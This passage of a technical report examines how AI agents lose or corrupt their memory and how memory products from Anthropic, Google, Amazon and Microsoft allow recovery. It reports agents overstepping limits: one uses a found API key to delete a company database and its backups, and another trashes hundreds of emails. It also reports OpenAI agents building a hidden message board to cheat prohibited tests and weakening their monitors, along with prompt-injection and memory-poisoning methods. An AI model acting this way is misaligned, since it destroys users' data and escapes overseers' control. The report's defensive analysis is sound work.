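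TechBriefly (2026) reported a loss of more than 200 emails. The Daily Star reported that the agent trashed and archived hundreds, which can usually be undone, but neither says whether Yue recovered them. The cause is also uncertain. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying that she had earlier removed instructions telling the agent to be proactive, might have missed some, and had not worked out that part.

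If Yue's explanation is right, summarising caused this failure, as it causes much benign drift. But the lost instruction was in the current session, not in a memory store, and the harm was sudden. The agent then saved a new rule requiring approval for bulk email operations. A later summary could lose that rule too. An approval step in the harness would not depend on the model remembering the rule.

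In April 2026 Cursor, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that, according to founder Jeremy Crane, the agent also deleted the database's backups in the same request. The outage lasted 30 hours.

Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives the account of Railway, the company that hosted the database. The agent was trying to fix an unrelated problem when it found a key on the user's computer that gave access to the customer's entire Railway account. A person who deleted the database through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but the agent sent its request directly to Railway's programming interface, which deleted the data immediately.

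TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports Crane's complaint that the backups were on the same volume as the live data. Abdelwahab writes that the request made the backups appear unavailable, but that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site and recovered all the data. Railway now applies its 48-hour delay to deletions made through the API and also delays the deletion of backups.

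That delay would have been long enough for PocketOS, which noticed the loss at once, but it would not cover a 60-hour weekend.

None of these three cases involved deleted agent memory, and none exactly fits any of the three main threat models. They were honest mistakes, like the faulty expiry rule. But Railway could not tell the PocketOS request from one sent by an intruder with a stolen key, because the key was valid and gave access to everything. Separate credentials and copies that the agent cannot reach, which are meant to defend against a compromised agent, would therefore also protect against this kind of mistake.

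A filter for injected instructions would not have helped in any of the three cases. A cap of 20 deletions an hour that also counted moves to the trash would have saved most of Yue's emails. The cap would have protected PocketOS only if Railway had counted the records inside the database, since the agent deleted them all with one request.

### A deletion prompt in an official release

In July 2025 an intruder added a malicious prompt to the code editor extension for Amazon Q, a coding assistant. AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q* (2025) reports that the prompt instructed the assistant to delete local files, cloud storage, servers and user accounts as part of a supposed cleaning task.

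AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) reports that an intruder used an access token with excessive permissions to add code to the extension's public repository. Amazon's build system automatically included the code in version 1.84.0, but a syntax error stopped it from running, so no customer lost data. AWS revoked the token, removed the code and released a new version.

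*Hacker Exposes Amazon Q Security Flaws Using Covert Code* (Johnivan, 2025) reports that the intruder wanted to warn users about the product's security. That may be why the prompt did no damage, but AWS mentions only the syntax error.

The attack used a prompt, but it fits the compromised-agent threat model because the intruder had altered the harness. A filter that checks outside documents would probably have missed a prompt that arrived inside trusted software. With the harness altered, any limit on deleting servers or storage would have to come from the cloud service.

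The prompt did not target agent memory, but an instruction to delete local files could also have removed an assistant's memories if they were stored as ordinary files on the same computer.

### The message board built by OpenAI's agents

In 2026 OpenAI's agents created a shared store of information in Artifactory, a repository from which they downloaded software packages. Nobody had intended it to serve as a memory. According to a timeline Willison published, an agent with an impossible task discovered on 8 May that it could write files there. A few days later another agent left a note asking whether anyone had a file that was missing from its task. Other agents found notes there and began to reply.

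OpenAI discovered the board in early July, after agents overloaded Artifactory and caused an outage. By 6 July it had cleared the messages and fixed the flaw the agents had been exploiting, and it believed this had solved the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). By 8 July agents in a new set of tests had started another board. OpenAI had taken away their ability to post messages in files, Fortune (2026) reported, so the agents created directories and used the names as messages.

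In its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR counted about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. OpenAI had meant to isolate these agents from one another. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

The board worked as a memory store because its contents outlasted the agents that wrote them. About ten hours after the board began, the agent that started it passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a much larger remaining budget. Agents also appear to have saved notes there in case their containers reset, since a reset would return an agent to an earlier state but leave the board unchanged. After 13 July, a later group of agents found the board and adopted some of its conventions.

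One of those conventions, signing messages, was a simple form of provenance. After an agent accidentally posted under another's name, at least 19 agents published cryptographic keys, and they had sent 429 signed messages by the end of 13 July. But one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

The agents were trying to cheat on their tests, which their instructions prohibited, so this case best fits the threat model of a compromised agent with a hostile model. METR found attempts to edit or delete messages but saw none succeed, and it reported no loss of legitimate agent memory. METR's account is incomplete because it relied heavily on other AI agents to read the transcripts, and these readers made mistakes.

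Resetting the agents' official memory would not have removed the board. Even after OpenAI wiped the board, the agents could still write to a place that others could read. Similarly, agents without memory tools in Das, Tay and colleagues' experiment used ordinary files instead. A team that wants a clean start therefore needs to find every location that one agent can write to and a later one can read.

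In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed more cases of its agents weakening the systems that monitored them. These cases are another reason to keep logs out of an agent's reach.

### Memory poisoning as marketing

Attempts to plant memories in deployed assistants are better documented than attempts to delete them. Over 60 days, Microsoft found 50 different prompts from 31 companies designed to influence an assistant's memory. Each was behind a link or a button, often labelled "Summarize with AI". When a user clicked it, the assistant opened with a prepared request to summarise the page and remember the company as a trusted source. Website owners can add these buttons with ready-made software.

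Every prompt came from a real business promoting itself, not from hackers or scammers. Microsoft found the prompts while reviewing links in email, so the figures are for attempts, not successful changes to memory. The prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time.

These links can also get past controls based on provenance, because the prepared text reaches the assistant as if the user had typed it. A rule that saves only the user's own messages worked well against hostile email, but it could let a company's advertisement into memory. To prevent this, the assistant would need to record that the text came from a link.

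Attackers appear to make little use of memory poisoning outside marketing. O'Flaherty reported in *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (3 November 2026) that attackers were not yet using it broadly and that most examples came from researchers. In August, TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* noted that the high success rates reported for the MINJA attack came from idealised conditions, and that researchers had done little testing of such attacks in realistic deployments.

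Neither article gives a rate. "Not broadly" is a judgement about known attacks, and poisoning is designed to go unnoticed. O'Flaherty's assessment is compatible with Microsoft's findings if self-promoting companies do not count as attackers. But the buttons used in the marketing campaigns could carry more harmful instructions, so a practical way to deliver them already exists.

### Why the cases do not give rates

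The OECD's incident monitor distinguishes demonstrations that an attack can work from incidents in which something went wrong in actual use. Its entry *Hackers Exploit Prompt Injection to Corrupt Google Gemini's Memory* classifies Rehberger's Gemini attack as a hazard because it had not caused actual widespread damage. His ChatGPT results belong in the same category. They are the closest match to the supplier's PDF, but they are not evidence that criminals have deleted anyone's memories.

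Whether a case becomes known also depends on who was affected and how noticeable the loss was. Lemkin, Yue and Crane all described sudden, obvious losses on X. A person with fewer followers might have restored a backup and told nobody. Companies can also be slow to publish details, as McLaughlin argued about the Amazon Q case in *AWS Took its Time Disclosing Security Flaw in AI Coding Tool*.

Slow drift rarely produces such a report. If the project assistant changes "14 March" to "late March" and the team misses its launch, people may blame poor planning and never check the memory. Even a sudden loss can go unnoticed, as when an AgingBench notebook lost 86 notes and later filled up again. Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can "Poison" Their Memories* describes a study of 2,614 simulated attacks in which slow changes could look normal at every step and become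 noticeable only later. Those changes were deliberate, but benign drift is hard to detect for the same reason, and there is no attacker for an investigator to find.

Incident databases can also contain errors. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), which has an AI-generated summary, describes the data loss as permanent, although Lemkin recovered the data. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists significant data loss, although Railway restored the database. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes the OpenClaw agent as having only "attempted" to delete emails. The record dates from 18 June, almost four months after the event. Anyone counting losses from these databases needs to check each case against accounts from the people and companies involved.

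Calculating an incident rate requires knowing how many agents could have caused an incident, which even a complete list of incidents would not show. Three accidental deletions would be alarming among 1,000 agents with permission to delete data, but not among ten million. Attacks on an agent's memory store may also go unrecognized, because a user who finds the store empty may assume that the software has a fault. The lack of a confirmed attack therefore does not show that such attacks are rare. Memory providers are in the best position to measure these risks, and could publish how many stores agents can delete from, how many mass deletions occur and how many of those the owners later reverse.

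## What deployed memory products can prevent and restore

Product documentation shows how a provider intends a memory service to work, but it is weaker evidence of how the service would perform under attack. Railway's 48-hour undo, for instance, did not protect PocketOS. A provider's own pages can also describe the same feature differently. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, which announced its memory service, lists rollback as a feature, but according to Anthropic's manual there is no restore command, so a developer has to fetch the old text and write it back.

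### What an agent can change in Anthropic's stores

In this service, each memory is a text file. A developer can attach up to eight memory stores to a session, and each one appears to the agent as a directory. The developer gives the agent either read-only or read-write access to each store, with read-write as the default.

The filesystem enforces this choice. If the supplier's PDF leads the model to try to delete a file from a read-only store, the filesystem rejects the command. The project team could keep contract dates and client preferences in a read-only store and give the assistant a writable one for its working notes.

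With read-only access, the assistant could not record a new launch date when the client changes it, so a person or a separate program would have to. The assistant could still write "late March" in its working notes, which would leave two dates to choose between. Read-only access restricts the agent's session, but somebody with an API key, the credential that programs use to call the service, can still edit the memories directly.

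Customers can also run agents on their own servers, where a worker program downloads a copy of each store and keeps it in sync. Security then also depends on that program and the machine it runs on.

A manipulated model with read-write access can do damage without deleting anything. The assistant could create 6,000 junk files and fill its store to the 10,000-memory limit. The old memories would remain readable, but the service would refuse new ones.

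Every change to a memory store adds a version to its history. Anthropic's *Memory Versions* explains that a deletion adds a version with no text, while the previous version still holds the deleted text. An administrator can redact an old version, which removes its text but keeps the record of who made the change and when. Anthropic gives agents no way to redact versions, so a deceived agent can't use redaction to erase the history.

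For an agent's changes, the history records the session but not the API key used to start it. An investigator who suspects a stolen key has to look up the session separately.

### A mass deletion noticed on day 12 or day 40

Suppose that the supplier's PDF leads the assistant to delete all 4,000 memories from a read-write store, and the team notices 12 days later. The team can recreate the memories from their versions:

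1. Search the history for deletions by that session, which gives the list of lost memories.
2. Fetch the version before each deletion.
3. Create each memory again with the old text.

The service returns at most 20 versions per request when it includes their text, so fetching 4,000 versions takes at least 200 requests. Recreating them takes another 4,000 requests. Someone would have to write a script to automate this.

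Some of the old versions may already be missing. As Anthropic's *Delete a Memory* makes clear, the retention period starts when the agent writes a version, not when it deletes the memory. The manual sets that period at 30 days. The service also keeps the recent versions of a live memory regardless of their age, but a deleted memory is no longer live. If the assistant last changed an entry L days before the attack, the documentation guarantees that the team can recover it D days after the attack only if

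D + L ≤ 30

On day 12, the guarantee covers entries that the assistant changed in the 18 days before the attack. If it changed 1,000 of the 4,000 entries in that time, the guarantee covers those 1,000. The other 3,000 might still be there, but Anthropic does not promise it. The entries most at risk are the stable ones, such as a client preference that has been correct since last spring.

The team can't extend the guarantee by saving every memory again each night, because an update that changes nothing does not create a version.

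By day 40, even entries written a minute before the attack are past the 30-day minimum, as are the records of their deletion. All 4,000 memories may be gone unless the team exported them, as Anthropic recommends for anyone who needs a longer history.

An intruder with a key that can delete the whole store can immediately destroy the store, its memories and all their versions. This takes one request containing only the store's ID, and Anthropic warns that the deletion is permanent. Requests to delete a single memory can include a safeguard that cancels the deletion if the text has changed since the program last read it. This prevents accidents between programs that share a store, but an attacker can leave it out.

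The deceived assistant works through the directory, so it can delete memories but not the store's history. If somebody had left an API key where the assistant could read it, as happened at PocketOS, it could delete the history too.

### Losing the last accurate version

The 30-day guarantee stops an attacker from pushing out last week's text with a burst of rewrites. Slow drift is harder to undo. Anthropic always keeps the recent versions of a live memory but does not specify in its manual how many count as recent. If the assistant wrote the launch date once and made it vaguer once, both versions probably remain available. But suppose it rewords the entry every day and first makes the date vaguer on 10 February. By 14 March, the last accurate version is 33 days old and there are 33 newer ones. It may no longer count as recent, so the service could delete it. The retention rule therefore suggests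 that frequent rewriting can remove the version needed to correct the entry, though this is an inference, not a documented failure.

Anthropic's *Dreams* describes a safer way to consolidate memories, which was still a research preview at the time of publication. A "dream" reads an existing memory store together with 1 to 100 past session transcripts, then writes a new store with duplicates merged and outdated entries replaced. It never changes the original store, so a person can compare the two stores and discard the new one.

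Reading transcripts should reduce the damage Zhang and colleagues found when a model based new lessons on old ones. But a year of daily sessions produces more than 100 transcripts, so much of the new store would still come from earlier memories. Replacing contradicted entries with the latest value could also keep the supplier's false date if it arrived last.

According to the manual, a team that adopts the new store can archive or delete the old one. Archiving makes a store permanently read-only. Deleting it also destroys its versions, so archiving is the better choice for a team worried about drift.

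### Microsoft 365 Copilot's checks on new memories

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work, relies more on checking what enters memory. According to Microsoft, classifiers look for prompt injection and remove hostile text before Copilot saves anything, and a check called Task Adherence compares an explicit memory write with what the user asked for.

In Microsoft's example, Copilot reads a document that contains a hidden instruction but does not act on it at first. Days later, an unrelated message from the user triggers the instruction, and Copilot changes its memory. Checking the document's effect on the first conversation would miss this attack. Task Adherence could catch it because the user's message gave no reason for the memory change.

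The same comparison should work well against an instruction to clear the project memory, since the developer asked only for a summary. It would be less useful if the developer asked the assistant to save the dates in the PDF and one was false, because saving the false date would match the request. Microsoft gives no success rates for either check.

One of Microsoft's five design principles is to "enforce boundaries outside the model". Fixed rules in software should control who can reach a memory, because instructions to a model are not a reliable barrier. Anthropic's read-only directories follow this principle. Copilot's classifiers and Task Adherence rely on assessments of content and intent, so they can make mistakes that a read-only directory can't. Microsoft also recommends recording a memory's provenance before saving it and reassessing it for tampering and age when the assistant retrieves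 it. Microsoft presents these principles as the framework for its future work, not as finished features.

Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about audit records. Microsoft reports in its account of the security design that organisations can search for a MemoryUpdated field in its Defender and Sentinel security tools and build alerts from it. But in its FAQ for administrators, as of May 2026, Microsoft says that memory actions produce no audit entries in Purview, its compliance product. The two statements may refer to different logs, or Microsoft may have added the feature after May. An administrator can check by changing and deleting a test memory and seeing what appears in each log.

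Copilot offers less help with recovery. It saves memories by default, merges related ones and updates old details automatically, according to Microsoft's user guide, and a single button deletes them all. Company retention policies and legal holds did not preserve these memories in May 2026, according to *Collecting Microsoft 365 Copilot Data with Microsoft Purview eDiscovery* (davidrobbins, 2026), a post on Microsoft's security blog. Administrators could search for and export them. In August, a Microsoft roadmap entry (2026) listed retention and historical versions as in development, with release planned for September.

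### Google keeps edits for a year and deletions for two days

Memory Bank, Google Cloud's memory service for agents, saves a revision whenever an agent creates or changes a memory. According to Google Cloud's *Memory revisions*, revisions last 365 days by default, and a command can return a memory to an earlier revision. If the assistant replaced the exact launch date with a vague one on 10 February, the team could restore the exact date on 14 March with one request. When Memory Bank consolidates information, the revision also shows what Memory Bank extracted from the new source before merging it, which helps to locate the error.

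Once an agent deletes a memory, however, this revision history remains accessible for at most 48 hours. The team that notices the deletion on day 12 is too late to recover it, as is a team that returns on Monday after a 60-hour weekend.

An attacker who overwrites all 4,000 memories would therefore do less lasting damage than one who deletes them. An operator who allowed the agent to update memories but not delete them could have a year to repair an attack instead of two days. But Memory Bank can also delete a memory during consolidation if new information appears to invalidate it. A false statement that the project has ended might trigger deletions without any delete command from the agent.

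A program can turn revisions off for a single request. The history would then keep the earlier revision but not show the new change. An intruder could hide an edit this way, so an operator needs a separate log of requests.

### Permanent deletion in Amazon's service

Amazon's AgentCore Memory has no recovery window for its extracted memories. AWS's *DeleteMemoryRecord* describes a deleted record as "permanently removed". But deleting a record requires a separate permission, so an operator can let an agent use its memory without letting it delete records.

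AgentCore also stores the raw events from which it extracts memories. According to AWS's *Memory*, the operator must choose a lifetime of 1 to 365 days for these events. AWS's toolkit for setting up the service in code defaults to 90 days. With that default, a team that notices an attack 12 days later could rebuild memories from the 78 days before the attack, if the events survived it. The rebuilt memories might differ from the lost ones, because a model would have to extract them again.

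Operators should check permissions before relying on them. AgentCore can create access roles automatically, and SecureW2's *AWS Bedrock ‘Agent God Mode’* reports that these roles let agents reach the memories of other agents in the same account. AWS's security team said nobody should use the automatic roles in production. Operators can also attach access rules to the memory itself, a feature Jinno noticed in March (*I tried the Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Memory that now supports resource-based policies*, 2026).

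The products compare as follows, using their documented defaults.

| | Anthropic memory stores | Google Memory Bank | Amazon AgentCore Memory | Microsoft 365 Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default access | Agent can read and write | Google's own agent runtime can read, write and generate memories | Depends on the role; automatic roles are too broad | Saves memories unless someone turns this off |
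| Recovery after a bad edit | Versions for at least 30 days, sometimes longer | Revisions for 365 days | Rebuild from raw events | Versions planned for September 2026 |
| Recovery after deletion | Until at least 30 days after the version was written | Up to 48 hours | Rebuild from raw events | No retention or hold as of May 2026 |
| Limiting deletion | Read-only access | Access roles | Separate delete permission | User controls and administrator tools |
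| Getting a copy out | Through the API | Through the API | Through the API | Administrator search and export |

The entry for Google's default access comes from Google Cloud's *Set up Memory Bank*.

The documented delete requests for Anthropic and AgentCore take effect without a second person's approval. Some services can also delete memories in bulk. Google's *Agent Platform API . reasoningEngines . memories* lists a purge command. Microsoft's *Delete memories by scope* describes a preview feature that removes every memory belonging to one user or group in Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building agents.

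### What OWASP and MITRE recommend

PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI06* summarises the defences for the memory-poisoning entry in OWASP's list of risks for agentic applications:

- check content before saving it
- separate memory by user and customer
- score entries by provenance
- let unverified entries decay
- have a person review high-risk recalls

Copilot automates the first of these. AWS leaves customers to protect their own agents against prompt injection. It compares prompt injection to SQL injection, in which an attacker slips commands into a database query, and which application developers, rather than the database provider, are expected to prevent. AWS advises developers to quarantine suspicious input and review it regularly.

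The products also differ in how they record provenance. Google lets developers label each revision with its data source, so a team could find every memory that came from the supplier. Anthropic records the session that made a change, but the team would have to read the transcript to find which document prompted it.

Letting unverified entries decay could remove a planted claim, but also a correct launch date that nobody had checked. None of the five defences in PointGuard AI's summary would restore a deleted memory.

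OWASP also has an open-source program, described in *OWASP Agent Memory Guard* (2026), that sits between an agent and its memory store. It screens every read and write and uses digital fingerprints to detect changes that bypass it. This check should expose an intruder who edits the storage directly, but not drift, because the agent makes those changes through the program.

MITRE's *AI Agent Context Poisoning*, an entry in the ATLAS catalogue, covers the same threat. The matching defence, reproduced in PromptRiskDB's *Memory Hardening*, includes external authentication and validation of memory updates, and checks on retrieved memories before the agent acts. Authenticating and validating updates could stop the supplier's PDF if the operator applies these controls to deletions as well as additions, but checks on retrieved memories can't help once an entry has been deleted.

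AWS's guidance is more useful for benign drift. AWS warns that some teams check only what arrives through the public interface, so the summaries that agents write during consolidation bypass the checks. Unsupported statements then persist, and agents build on them in later sessions. AWS also warns about monitoring that records memory events without alerting anyone, which is a serious weakness when the recovery window is 48 hours.

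### Settings an operator has to add

With default settings, Google's year of revisions is best suited to drift, and Anthropic's version history to a mass deletion by a manipulated model, if somebody notices the deletion within days. Copilot's checks mainly address poisoning. None of these defaults is enough against an intruder with an administrator's key, who could delete an Anthropic store along with its history, wait out Google's 48 hours or use AgentCore's permanent deletion.

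On Anthropic's service, the project team would need to make several changes:

- **Limit what the assistant can write.** Agreed facts go in a read-only store and working notes in a read-write one.
- **Keep API keys away from the agent.** The key that can delete stores should not be on any computer the agent can search.
- **Export every night.** The copies should go to an account that the key can't reach. At one kilobyte per memory, 90 nightly copies take up about 360 megabytes. Genuine erasure requests must apply to these copies too.
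- **Watch for deletions.** The manual describes no cap, but a program could check the history every hour and alert a person if one session has deleted more than 20 memories.
- **Compare important entries with their sources before 30 days have passed.** The 90-day checks in the earlier example would be too infrequent to guarantee that the accurate version still exists.

A team using Memory Bank should export its memories as well. On AgentCore, the operator should replace the automatic roles and leave the delete permission out of the agent's role. Withholding that permission helps only if the agent can't destroy records by overwriting them. Copilot administrators should set alerts for memory changes and confirm that deletions also trigger them.

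Each team should also practise restoring test memories, including some last changed more than 30 days earlier. In Anthropic's case, this would show whether old versions survive a deletion, which is unclear from the documentation.
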